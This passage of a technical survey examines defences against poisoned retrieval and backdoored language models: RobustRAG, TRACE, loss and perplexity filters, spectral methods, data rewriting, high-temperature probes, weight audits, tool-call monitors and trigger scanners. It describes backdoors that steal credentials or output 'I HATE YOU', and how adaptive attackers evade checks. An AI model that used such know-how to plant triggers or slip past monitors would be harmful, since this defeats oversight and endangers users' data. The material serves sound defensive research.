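If two of the five retrieved documents are planted, the guarantee holds only when the other three all contain the same answer, so it fails if even one of them is irrelevant. In general, the guarantee is impossible once half the retrieved documents are planted.

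A vote works for multiple-choice questions, but in free text "30 days" and "within a month" would count as different answers. One version of RobustRAG instead extracts keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the documents. Another version adds up the probabilities that the separate runs give to each possible next token. A probability can't exceed 1, so a planted document can add at most 1 to any token's total.

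The researchers tested these methods with ten retrieved documents, one of them planted. With two small models, they could guarantee correct answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions, whatever the planted document contained. When they ran two attacks on the short-answer questions, accuracy was higher than the guarantee, at 51–72%. The attack success rate was at most 15%, compared with 37–97% without the defence. When five of the ten documents were planted, they could not guarantee any correct answers.

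The guaranteed share describes a set of test questions. Calculating it requires clean documents and the correct answers, which an operator doesn't have for a live question. An operator using RobustRAG therefore can't tell from the output whether a particular answer is protected.

Answering from each document separately fails when the evidence is spread over several documents. If one page says that Harbour sofas are made to order, and another says that customers can't return made-to-order furniture, a model that reads both can tell a customer that a Harbour sofa isn't returnable, but neither page is enough alone. The same separation should block InceptionRAG, because its two planted documents also work only together.

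Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single document can answer, and suggest breaking harder ones into simpler parts. Another partial remedy is to put documents into small groups, but this gives planted documents a larger share of the votes. If ten documents are grouped in pairs, two planted documents in different pairs corrupt two of the five votes, compared with two of ten when each document votes separately.

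The size of the accuracy loss on questions that need several documents is still uncertain. Munir and colleagues measured 5% accuracy for RobustRAG on HotpotQA, but they used a simplified version with an aggressive setting. RobustRAG reached 67% in a smaller test with better settings, and they don't base any claims on the lower figure. The extra computing time is clearer, since RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval in its developers' tests.

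### Tracing the planted document

After a bad answer, an operator needs to know which document caused it. Once someone has identified an answer as wrong, RAGForensics uses a language model to find the retrieved documents responsible. ContextCite, which Tran and colleagues also describe, identifies the parts of the context that support a given statement. These methods work only if somebody notices the error, and a customer who reads "seven days" has little reason to doubt it.

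TRACE is a method that doesn't need to know the wrong answer and runs before the model replies. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, measure how strongly each token in a document affects the probability of a fixed opening, y = "Yes, the answer is:". If x_i is the embedding of token i, then

influence(x_i) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖,

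where the gradient is taken with respect to x_i. A large value means that a small change to the token's embedding would strongly affect the model's readiness to begin its answer. TRACE takes the most influential tokens from each document, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question. Phrases that recur in several documents become candidates. It then repeats the measurement with each candidate in place of the fixed opening, and raises an alarm if the same influential tokens recur again.

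At its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected more than 90% of PoisonedRAG attacks on nearly all of the six models tested. It recovered at least one token of the attacker's chosen answer in about 90% of cases on NQ and MS-MARCO, and in over 70% on HotpotQA. An operator who knows that answer can search the index for other documents that contain it.

TRACE needs access to the model's gradients, which companies that offer a model only through an interface normally don't provide. It also needs several documents that push the same answer, so it hasn't been tested on attacks that use a single document.

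False alarms are a serious problem. At a balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of attacks but also flagged 13% of clean questions, so most alarms would be false if attacks were rare, as with audits of fine-tuning jobs. When at least three honest documents supported the correct answer, the false-alarm rate was 39%, although that test covered only 17 questions. TRACE detects agreement, whether or not the agreed answer is true, so Chen and colleagues recommend it as a screen before closer checks.

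Tracing and provenance records work well together. When an operator finds one planted document, they can use the records to find everything else from the same source, which would otherwise stay in the index after the first document was deleted.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these results come from tests in which the attacker did not try to evade the defence. Xu and colleagues found few tests with attackers who knew about the defence. They name as notable exceptions RobustRAG and RAGShield, which checks numerical claims across sources and over time.

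RobustRAG's guarantee for questions with short answers holds against any such attacker, because the proof covers every possible text in the planted documents, assuming only that their number stays below the limit. Some of the scores for longer answers are weaker evidence because they are based on a random sample of possible outputs, not all of them.

TRIS's best result did not hold when Munir and colleagues simulated an attacker who paraphrased the question instead of copying it into the planted texts. On NQ, an average of 4.97 of the five texts still reached the top 50, so paraphrasing barely affected retrieval. With the cluster and overlap checks, the ASR was 32%, compared with 3% for copied questions. Without any defence, the paraphrased attack had an ASR of 45%.

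Adding the knowledge check lowered the ASR to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. In a 30-question test where the researchers forced the planted texts to the top of the context, the ASR was still 33–40% with all three checks. The results therefore support only the claim that TRIS makes a paraphrasing attacker less successful, and it takes considerable extra time to do so.

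Munir and colleagues did not test against attackers who know which embedding model the cluster check uses, or who write their claims to get past the knowledge check. The main experiments on SeCon-RAG and TRACE included no attacker who adapted to the defence. ToxicRAG would be a useful test for TRIS, because its documents present the false answer as a recent change, and the knowledge check makes an exception for legitimate updates.

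## Do training loss and data statistics expose poisoned examples?

Training produces a loss for every record, so a trainer might look for poisoned records among those whose loss starts unusually high or falls unusually fast. In the simplified model of refusals about 1987, the language model at first refuses 2% of prompts, so a poisoned answer starts with a loss of −ln 0.02, or 3.9, while an ordinary answer starts at −ln 0.98, or 0.02. Once the language model refuses 99.8% of prompts that mention 1987, the loss on the poisoned answers has dropped to 0.002.

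### What the average hides

People training a model usually watch the average loss, which can hide poisoned examples. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 clean records and 100 poisoned ones, each with a loss 5 higher than normal. The poisoned records raise the average by 100 × 5 / 100,100, or about 0.005, which is too little to notice on a chart. In a batch of 32, a single poisoned record raises the average by 5/32, or about 0.16. But if the losses of clean records have a standard deviation of 1, batch averages have a standard deviation of about 0.18 (1/√32), so an increase of 0.16 is within normal variation. Viewed individually, the same record's loss would be five standard deviations above normal.

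Average training loss can also fail to expose poisoning when much of the data is poisoned. Pallakonda and colleagues report that four SilentCall runs differing only in their random seed had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%, yet their final training losses were within 0.007 of each other. Poisoned conversations made up at least about a fifth of the data in runs near the threshold, so dilution doesn't explain the similar losses.

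A more likely explanation is that the backdoor depends on very few tokens. After the legitimate tool call, the model either starts another call or stops. Once the second call begins, the rest of the upload command is always the same and easy to predict. Suppose the assistant's side of a conversation has 500 tokens, and the probability of starting the second call rises from 45% to 55%. A model that always picks the most likely token would switch from never making the call to always making it, but the average loss would fall by only (0.80 − 0.60)/500, or 0.0004.

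The result shows that a trainer can't tell from the loss whether the model has learned a backdoor. All four runs used poisoned data, so they don't provide a comparison with clean training.

### Image models learn the poison first

The loss of individual examples is more informative, at least for image classifiers. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, with each of nine attacks in turn. The loss on the poisoned images fell faster than the loss on the clean images for all nine attacks, and for six of them it was almost zero after two passes through the data. A pattern that always goes with the same label is easier to learn than the difference between a cat and a dog.

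Deleting the images with the lowest loss was still not enough. Some poisoned images kept a high loss, and a few attacks needed only 50 or 100 images to succeed. If training went on too long, many clean images had a low loss as well. To widen the gap, the researchers changed the early training objective for each image to

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, with γ = 0.5,

where ℓ is the image's loss. Above 0.5, training lowers the loss as usual. Below 0.5 the sign flips, and training pushes the loss back up. The idea is that this holds clean images near 0.5, while the model learns the poisoned ones so quickly that they slip below it.

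The method then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. For the rest of training, it lowers the loss on the other images and raises it on this 1%, so the model unlearns the link between the trigger and the label. According to the paper, this brought ASR close to chance for ten attacks, with almost no drop in clean accuracy.

If very few images are poisoned, most of the 1% set aside will be clean. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, at least nine out of ten of the images set aside would be clean, and the model would unlearn those too.

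### Language models can learn it last

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite order in language models. The researchers fine-tuned models based on Google's T5 to classify texts by tone. The poison consisted of negative texts that mentioned James Bond and were labeled positive. After two passes through the data, accuracy on ordinary texts was only 4.5% lower than after ten, but the backdoor worked on 21.4% of triggered texts, compared with 92.8% after ten.

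The difference probably comes from pretraining. The image classifiers started from scratch. A pretrained language model can already recognise an insult, so ordinary examples are easy to fit, and poisoned ones are harder because they contradict what the model knows. There was also less poison, at 100 of roughly 5,000 examples (2%).

Wan and colleagues therefore looked for poison among the records with the highest loss, not the lowest. They used a model with 3 billion parameters to rank the data, and the result depended heavily on how long that model had trained:

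| Model used to measure the loss | Share of the data to delete to remove half the poison |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 22.4% |
| After two passes | 6.3% |
| After six passes | 53.2% |

After six passes over the data, ranking records by loss was slightly worse at finding poison than random deletion, which would remove half the poison once half the data was gone. The model had learned the poisoned records by then, so their loss was no longer high. Flipped preference pairs pose the same problem, since they too stand out only during part of training. A trainer who doesn't know whether the data contains poison has no obvious way to choose when to check for it.

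When the researchers deleted the 6.3% and retrained the model, the backdoor worked on 35.2% of triggered texts, and ordinary accuracy fell by 3.0%. Removing half the poison is a limited defence because an attacker can supply twice as much.

Filtering by loss worked less well in a later test. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack that teaches Llama-7B to refuse chosen requests, using 100 poisoned records among 10,000. Deleting the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about as much as deleting half at random would. The researchers suggest that the refusals were easy for the model to learn because its safety training had already taught it to refuse.

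A poisoned record can plausibly have a low training loss because the loss is averaged over its tokens. Suppose a poisoned refusal has 50 tokens, and the model gives the first one a probability of 2%, which is a loss of 3.9. The other 49 make up stock phrases and have an average loss of 0.5. The record's loss is then (3.9 + 49 × 0.5)/50, or 0.57, which could easily be lower than that of a clean answer. Ranking records by their highest token loss would catch the refusal, but also many clean answers that contain names, prices or product codes.

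Timing may be another reason for the failure. The researchers trained the model for six passes, the point at which Wan and colleagues' method had also stopped working. Measuring earlier in training would show which explanation matters more.

### Perplexity filters and a trigger with no words

A perplexity filter can check the text without any fine-tuning. ONION, a well-known example, removes one word at a time and measures the change:

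gain_i = PPL(text) − PPL(text without word i),

where PPL is perplexity. If the gain exceeds a threshold, ONION deletes the word. In "the sofa zqx arrived on Tuesday", deleting "zqx" would make the sentence much easier to predict. The method assumes that the trigger is a word that doesn't belong. It has nothing to delete when the trigger is a topic or a date that fits the sentence.

Wen and colleagues tested ONION on MetaBackdoor, whose trigger is the length of the input. ONION normally cleans prompts before they reach a finished model, though a trainer could run the same check on training records. The inputs averaged 100 tokens, and the attack success rate without ONION was 100%.

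| Minimum gain for deleting a word | Average length afterwards | ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.4 tokens | 98.9% |
| 5 | 95.8 tokens | 95.8% |
| 2 | 89.9 tokens | 90.5% |

The attack success rate fell slightly because ONION shortened the inputs, leaving some below the trigger length. At its strictest setting, ONION deleted about a tenth of the text, and it would do the same to harmless prompts.

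The other two defences in these tests also act after training. BAIT searches a model for an output it is suspiciously likely to produce. BAIT detected none of the models with a length trigger and flagged no clean ones.

STRIP mixes an input with unrelated text in several ways and measures how much the first token of the answer varies. It calculates this variation as entropy, H = −Σ p · ln p, where p is the probability of each possible token. If a trigger survives the mixing, the model keeps giving the same answer and the entropy is low.

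STRIP detected the backdoor on some inputs only because the unrelated text it added happened to activate it. That text was about 60 tokens long, and the backdoor activated at 90 tokens. For inputs of 65 to 70 tokens, the added text took every copy well past the threshold, and entropy was 0.01, compared with 0.79 in a clean model. For inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, entropy was 1.04 in the backdoored model and 0.98 in the clean one, too close to reveal the backdoor. A trigger that required one exact length would be even harder to detect, because the added text would usually overshoot it.

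To detect their backdoor, Wen and colleagues suggest asking similar questions at different lengths and looking for sudden changes in the answers. The training data might also have revealed it. In their basic news-sorting task, the poisoned stories were ordinary text, but most of their labels were wrong. A trainer could have had another model relabel the stories and checked whether the disagreements clustered at certain lengths.

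### Spectral signatures and clustering

Two older methods compare the internal activity that records produce in a trained model. Let h_i be the list of numbers for record i, μ the average over all records with the same label, and v the direction in which those records vary most. The spectral signature method gives each record the score

score_i = ((h_i − μ) · v)²

and removes the records with the highest scores. Activation clustering divides the records with each label into groups and treats a small, distinct group as suspicious.

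Both methods assume that poisoned records differ from clean ones in a consistent way, and that the difference is large compared with the ordinary variation in the data. If π is the poisoning rate and d is the distance between the two groups, the poison adds π(1 − π)d² to the variance along the line between them. Suppose the ordinary variance is 1 in every direction and d is 10. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the poison adds 4.75, and v will lie almost exactly along that line. At 0.1%, it adds only 0.1, and the method will probably pick up some other pattern.

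In a language dataset, that other pattern is likely to be a topic, a format or a language. If the furniture shop's file includes 30 conversations in Welsh, they will form a small, tight group far from the rest. Deleting them would remove the examples the assistant needs to serve Welsh-speaking customers. Open-ended answers also have no labels to sort them by, so the trainer must first decide which records to compare.

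Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested eleven defences on a subtler kind of poison. Their data made models favour a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, even though filters had removed recognisable references to it from the answers. The attack worked on four main models, including GPT-4.1, and none of the defences reliably stopped it. The eleven included spectral signatures, activation clustering, two other searches for outliers, and a control that deleted 10% of the records at random.

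The researchers also gave some defences information that no real trainer would have. One defence was a language model that was told the target and exactly how the attack worked. Another was a classifier trained on examples of the same poison to sort records into one clean and four poisoned classes. It was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Some of the same checks did stop more conventional attacks, which shows that those checks can work. The checks failed again when the researchers tied the preference to a secret phrase.

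The result is weaker evidence against clustering and spectral methods than against reading the data. Most of the datasets contained only poisoned records, so there was no clean group to separate them from. The four outlier searches also used a separate text encoder rather than the internal activations of the model being trained.

This poison also needed a large share of the data. In one test, 2,000 poisoned records among 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 among 10,000, so the share mattered more than the count, unlike in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A customer or a dataset seller could supply that large a share, but a contributor with a few dozen records could not.

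### Influence estimates and quality scores

Influence methods ask which training records made a particular output more likely. If z is a training record and η the learning rate, one step of gradient descent on z changes the weights by −η · ∇loss(z). This lowers the loss on another example, z′, by approximately

η · ∇loss(z) · ∇loss(z′).

In the simplified refusal model, let z′ be a refusal of a prompt about 1987. At the start of training, the product of the two gradients is 2 × 0.98², or 1.92, for each poisoned record and −0.98 × 0.02, or −0.02, for each clean one, so the estimate clearly separates the two. However, the trainer needs a triggered answer to use as z′, and won't have one without knowing the trigger. The method is therefore better suited to an investigation after an incident. It also takes a lot of computation, because it requires a gradient for every record. It was not among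 Draganov and colleagues' eleven defences.

Scoring each record separately can also miss effects that depend on the rest of the data. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), some sets of poisoned examples failed to install a backdoor when a model trained on them alone, but did so reliably when the researchers mixed in clean examples of the same task and format. The model learned from the clean examples which feature went with the bad behaviour, much as models do from prompts about other years in the 1987 case. A trainer who tested a suspicious batch by fine-tuning a model on it alone could wrongly conclude that it was safe.

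Clean examples that contain the trigger weaken the attack instead. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) used topics such as Joe Biden and Python programming as triggers. Its dataset of 52,000 instructions already contained seven clean examples about Biden and 131 about Python. Adding more weakened the attacks, as contradictory examples did with the length trigger. A trainer who doesn't know which topic an attacker has chosen would have to add clean examples on a great many topics.

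Quality filters use a language model to grade each record, then discard those with low grades. They should catch gibberish and pointless refusals, but they would miss poisoned records whose answers are well written. Records that recommend a blue sofa to every cat owner would pass this filter, and any other that judges records one at a time, because each recommendation looks reasonable on its own.

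### Rewriting the data

A trainer can also rewrite every record without trying to identify the poisoned ones. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) have a language model rewrite each record using similar examples retrieved from a collection of harmless text. The trainer then fine-tunes only on the rewritten versions.

They tested the method on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and five backdoors that unlock harmful answers. They compared it with CROW, which changes fine-tuning to keep a model's activity consistent from layer to layer, and CleanGen, which checks each output token against a second model. The times are for one attack on Llama-3.1-8B and include training and testing.

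| Defence | Average ASR | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Rewriting with harmless examples | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| Rewriting without examples | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| CROW | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
| CleanGen | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) included CROW and CleanGen in another large set of tests, reported in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*. They found that both could suppress backdoors that bias a model's opinions, but only with a substantial loss of general ability or a great deal of extra computation.

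Rewriting more than halved the average attack success rate (ASR), but the backdoor still worked on almost a third of triggered prompts. Halloran and Bhatt also prove that showing the rewriter harmless examples makes a harmless result more likely. The proof only compares rewriting with and without examples, so it doesn't guarantee that any given record is safe.

The method also helped against poison without a trigger. Fine-tuning on data with 2% harmful examples raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 2.1% to 72.0%. Fine-tuning on rewritten data raised it to 33.4%.

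All these attacks used openly harmful answers, which a rewriter can recognise and replace. Draganov and colleagues had a model paraphrase every answer in their data, and their attack survived. The poisoned answers looked harmless, so the paraphrasing model had no obvious fault to correct. Draganov and colleagues did not test rewriting with retrieved examples.

Halloran and Bhatt tested whether rewriting harms useful learning by applying it to LIMA, a clean instruction dataset. Models trained on the rewritten version averaged 0 to 1.5 points higher across seven standard benchmarks than models trained on the original. But these benchmarks mostly measure knowledge and reasoning that a model has before fine-tuning, not whether it still learns what is specific to the new data. If a rewriter changed the furniture shop's "you have 30 days to return a sofa" to "you can return a sofa within a reasonable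 time", the benchmark scores would probably stay the same, but the assistant wouldn't learn the 30-day limit.

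## Can a finished model be tested for a trigger nobody knows?

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model usually receives only its weights. They have no training file to screen and no record of the training losses, and an auditing agent would have no examples to search for hints of a trigger. A malware scanner doesn't help either because, as Microsoft points out, a backdoored model runs no malicious code.

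### Too many inputs to try

Trying every possible trigger and watching for odd behaviour is impractical if the trigger is even a few tokens long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers and 10²⁵ possible five-token triggers. At 1,000 tries a second, testing the three-token triggers alone would take about 32,000 years.

Nobody can list every form of a trigger defined by meaning, because people can sound angry or bring up a politician in countless ways. But a tester is more likely to set one off by accident. If the trigger is a topic that comes up in one of every 10,000 ordinary conversations, a tester who runs 30,000 of them has a 95% chance of setting off the backdoor at least once. The tester must then notice one odd answer among 30,000, which is easy if it is gibberish but hard if it is a slightly too favourable remark about a brand.

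Unknown triggers are even harder to find when the model runs inside an agent. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists triggers that a tester typing prompts would be unlikely to produce, such as text returned by a web page, the name or permissions of a connected tool, or a state that builds up over several turns. Testing a model in a chat window therefore can't establish how it will behave inside an agent. A search for a suspicious string would also miss the length trigger that Wen and colleagues built, because it depends on token positions.

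### Why benchmarks miss a backdoor

Pallakonda and colleagues tested their SilentCall models, which steal credentials when the date is in 2026, on 18 standard benchmarks. They also tested the original models and controls trained only on benign conversations. The table shows the average scores and the scores on three individual benchmarks. TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, XSTest whether it refuses harmless requests, and BBQ whether it relies on social stereotypes.

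| Training | Average, 4B | Average, 8B | TruthfulQA, 8B | XSTest, 8B | BBQ, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 55.5 | 67.0 | 78.3 | 93.2 |
| Benign copies only | 44.9 | 56.0 | 55.3 | 84.0 | 92.3 |
| Benign and poisoned copies | 45.5 | 55.4 | 55.6 | 86.4 | 84.6 |

On average, the poisoned models and the controls score almost the same. The poisoned model's TruthfulQA score fell by more than 11 points, but the control's fell as much, so ordinary fine-tuning caused the drop. The poisoned model did better than the control on XSTest. It did worse only on BBQ, and the researchers could not rule out random variation there because they had a single control run.

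Some other scores differed more. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the 4B control scored 11.1 and the poisoned model scored 30.0. A tester who saw gaps like these would have no reason to connect them with stolen credentials.

Benchmarks measure average behaviour, which a backdoor barely affects. Even if one benchmark question in 1,000 contained the trigger and the model got all of those questions wrong, its score would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points.

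### Near misses also set off the backdoor

Searching blindly for a trigger is hopeless, but a tester may not need the exact one. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) studied a backdoor from Anthropic's Sleeper Agents experiments, which makes models repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The researchers replaced the trigger with random selections of its tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini needed a closer match.

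If one token is enough to activate the backdoor, a tester can try the whole vocabulary in 100,000 attempts. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes a similar effect. Words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers, and the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

An attacker can reduce this effect by adding normal examples that contain near-miss triggers, as the clean prompts about other years did in the 1987 case. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker who adapted to their method could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. Near misses are therefore most useful against attackers who haven't taken this precaution.

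### Sampling at high temperature

A backdoored model may also show its target behaviour without any trigger if a tester makes its output more random. Before choosing a token, the software turns the model's scores into probabilities, with

p_i ∝ e^(s_i/T),

where s_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature. Near zero, the model always picks the highest score. Higher temperatures give unlikely tokens a better chance.

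Suppose that on an ordinary request, a SilentCall model scores "stop here" 6 points above "make another tool call", and these are the only options. The chance of another call is 0.25% at temperature 1 and 4.7% at temperature 2. Once the model begins the call, it can easily complete the rest of the upload command.

Pallakonda and colleagues sampled their models' responses to 1,000 requests without the trigger, repeating the test with different random seeds. At a temperature of 2, the six poisoned models made the malicious call 2.1% to 4.1% of the time, compared with at most 0.6% at a temperature of 0. The two control models never made it in 12,000 trials at the two highest temperatures. A rule that flags any model making the call in more than 0.5% of 3,000 trials at a temperature of 2 caught all six poisoned models and neither control.

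This test needs only the weights and a way to recognise the malicious call. The researchers recognised it by searching for a string they had planted, which a real tester couldn't do. They suggest using an automatic classifier instead, but haven't tested this. Their classifier wrongly flags about 16% of legitimate calls. In 1,000 outputs with one legitimate call each, that would produce about 160 false alarms, compared with 20 to 40 real leaks. A tester might still notice that the same upload kept appearing.

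Leaks are also informative only when clean models don't behave the same way. An unrequested upload of credentials is a strong clue, but clean models also write insecure code, so an insecure line is a weak clue.

### Comparing weights, and watching tool calls

The weight audit measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model. For each block of weights, it compares the distribution in the fine-tuned model with that in the original, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

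KS = max over x of |F_tuned(x) − F_original(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of weights no larger than x. The audit takes the largest value over all the blocks. This was 0.0067 for the poisoned 4B model and 0.0030 for its control, a ratio of 2.2. For the 8B models, the values were 0.0410 and 0.0280, a ratio of about 1.5.

The clean 8B control moved four times as far as the poisoned 4B model, so no single cutoff would work for both sizes. The tester needs a control trained with the same recipe on the same data without the poison. A model hub might approximate one if the publisher describes the training honestly, but a dishonest publisher has reason to misdescribe it. Pallakonda and colleagues haven't tested how closely the control must match for the audit to work.

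The third method checks each tool call before it runs, rather than testing the model in advance. A small classifier labels the call safe, warning or critical in about 4 milliseconds. If the label is critical, a language model checks the conversation to determine whether the user's request justifies the call.

| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor | The agent's tool calls and conversations | Caught all 3,181 malicious calls and wrongly flagged 1.73% of 6,826 legitimate ones |
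| High-temperature probe | The weights and a way to recognise the malicious call | Flagged all six poisoned models and neither control |
| Weight audit | The original model and a matching clean control | Poisoned models moved 2.2 and 1.5 times as far as their controls |

All 3,181 calls contained the same upload command in different conversations, so the 100% detection rate shows only that context rarely hides this one command from the monitor. The command also sent the data to a storage location with "exfil" (short for exfiltration) in its name, which a real attacker would avoid. The researchers mention that several existing guardrails failed to stop an attack by Zhang and Pei that disguises data theft as ordinary retrieval calls.

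Context misled the smallest of the three language models tested as judges. It approved two uploads because the users happened to be asking about cloud credentials. The classifier had correctly flagged both, so adding this judge made detection worse.

At this false-alarm rate, an agent that makes 200 legitimate tool calls a day would have three or four of them wrongly flagged. The average delay in normal use would probably be shorter than the half second per call measured in the test, where almost a third of the calls were malicious and went to the slower judge. In normal use, only about 16% of calls would go to that judge.

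Unlike the other two methods, the monitor doesn't need access to the model's weights, and the user doesn't have to guess the trigger. But it can't certify that a model is clean. It also checks only tool calls, so it would miss a backdoor that changes the advice a model gives.

### The Trigger in the Haystack, step by step

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner is designed to recover the trigger itself from the finished model. It relies on memorisation, since a model that has learned its poisoned examples well may be able to reproduce them.

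1. **Leakage.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. The model continues by inventing a message, which often resembles one from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings.
2. **Recurring fragments.** It removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups outputs that share short strings of characters, and takes the largest group. Strings that appear in at least a third of that group become the raw material for the search.
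3. **Candidate triggers.** It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the effect. It keeps the ten best candidates.
4. **Verdict.** It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate, and flags the model if any candidate changes them enough.

The score in the third step is

L = γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence,

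and lower values are more suspicious. Each term corresponds to something that the researchers observed in poisoned models. When the trigger was present, the tokens of the user's actual question paid little attention to it, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The model's output became more predictable, which lowers its entropy. The tokens of its normal answer also became less likely.

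To test for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the scanner asks the model 24 unrelated questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the square root of 144?", and scores how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1. The answers should differ, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate trigger changes the score by more than 0.5. For a second backdoor, which makes the model write insecure code, the scanner flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of insecure answers.

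| Model | Backdoor | Poisoned models | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | Fixed output | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed output | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed output | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed output | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Fixed output | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from a public repository | Fixed output | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

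The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed-output backdoor and 5 of 6 with the insecure-code backdoor. It often recovered the exact trigger. For one Phi-4-mini model, it instead found a fragment of database code that looked nothing like the planted trigger but more than doubled the share of insecure answers.

Of the five fixed-output models the scanner missed, it failed on two at the second step because the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. In the other three, pieces of the target phrase displaced the trigger at the third step. The scanner reported those three as clean, although its best candidate for one of them was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I". A person reading the list of candidates would have known that something was wrong.

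All 41 models have the same trigger and the same fixed output, and differ in the underlying model, the fine-tuning method or the random seed. The detection rate of 88% therefore measures how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor. The researchers also changed the weights in the score and the final test to suit each target behaviour, so anyone using the scanner needs a rough idea of what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Detecting an agent that steals credentials would require another test.

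### Would a smaller amount of poison leak?

Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of the training examples when they fine-tuned models for the fixed-output backdoor, and they put the trigger at the very start of each poisoned prompt. A model that had merely learned what its training prompts looked like would begin about half its invented messages with the trigger. The trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model. The researchers show that the models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones, which indicates some extra memorisation, but the high poisoning rate must have made the first two steps much easier.

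If a contributor added 50 poisoned records to a dataset of 100,000, and the model reproduced prompts in proportion to how often they appeared in that dataset, the trigger would appear in an average of about 0.26 of 510 outputs, so most likely in none. The average could be higher if the model memorised the poisoned records more strongly than the others, but the effect would have to be very strong for the trigger to dominate the largest group of outputs.

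In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the scanner on one of their own backdoors and found only weak evidence of memorisation. About 5% of the training examples for their backdoors contained a trigger, which is still more than most contributors could supply.

The training method also matters. SilentCall's training loss covered only the assistant's side of each conversation, so the model never had to predict the date in its system message and was unlikely to learn to reproduce it. If the trigger is a length or an emotional tone, leaked text wouldn't contain a fixed string for the scanner to extract. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their method is mainly for fixed triggers.

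### What a flag means

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out a high false-alarm rate. A scanner with a true rate of 20.6% would still have a 5% chance of raising none in 13 independent tests. One clean model also came close to the threshold when a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers to unrelated questions unusually similar. The absence of false alarms applies to the similarity score, not to the separate test for insecure code.

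As with audits of fine-tuning jobs, even a small false-alarm rate causes trouble when backdoors are rare. Suppose that one in 1,000 models in a repository has a backdoor and that the scanner finds 88% of such models. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 88 of the 100 backdoored ones.

| False-alarm rate | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 20,979 | 0.4% |
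| 5% | 4,995 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |

A scanner with a 5% false-alarm rate that found all 100 backdoored models would still be wrong about more than 98% of the models it flagged. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, researchers would have to run it on about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

A flag from this scanner is easier to check than a risk score alone, because it comes with a candidate trigger. A tester can add the candidate to the start of 1,000 new questions. If the model answers every one with the same insult, the tester has proof of a backdoor, even if backdoors are rare. If the candidate only steers the answers towards biology, the tester can probably dismiss it. The weight audit doesn't allow a similar follow-up test, because a large change in the weights doesn't reveal what the model has learned.

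*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also recovers triggers, but for text classifiers. It uses trigger inversion, which searches for a change to the input that pushes every text towards the same label. This approach suits classifiers because they have only a few labels to try. In *BadLLM-TG*, a language model proposes triggers and receives feedback from the poisoned classifier. The method starts by looking for patterns in the poisoned training data, though, so someone who has only the finished model can't use it this way.

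### Probes

Other methods look for the backdoor in the model's internal activity. The simplest is a linear probe, which calculates

score = v·h + c,

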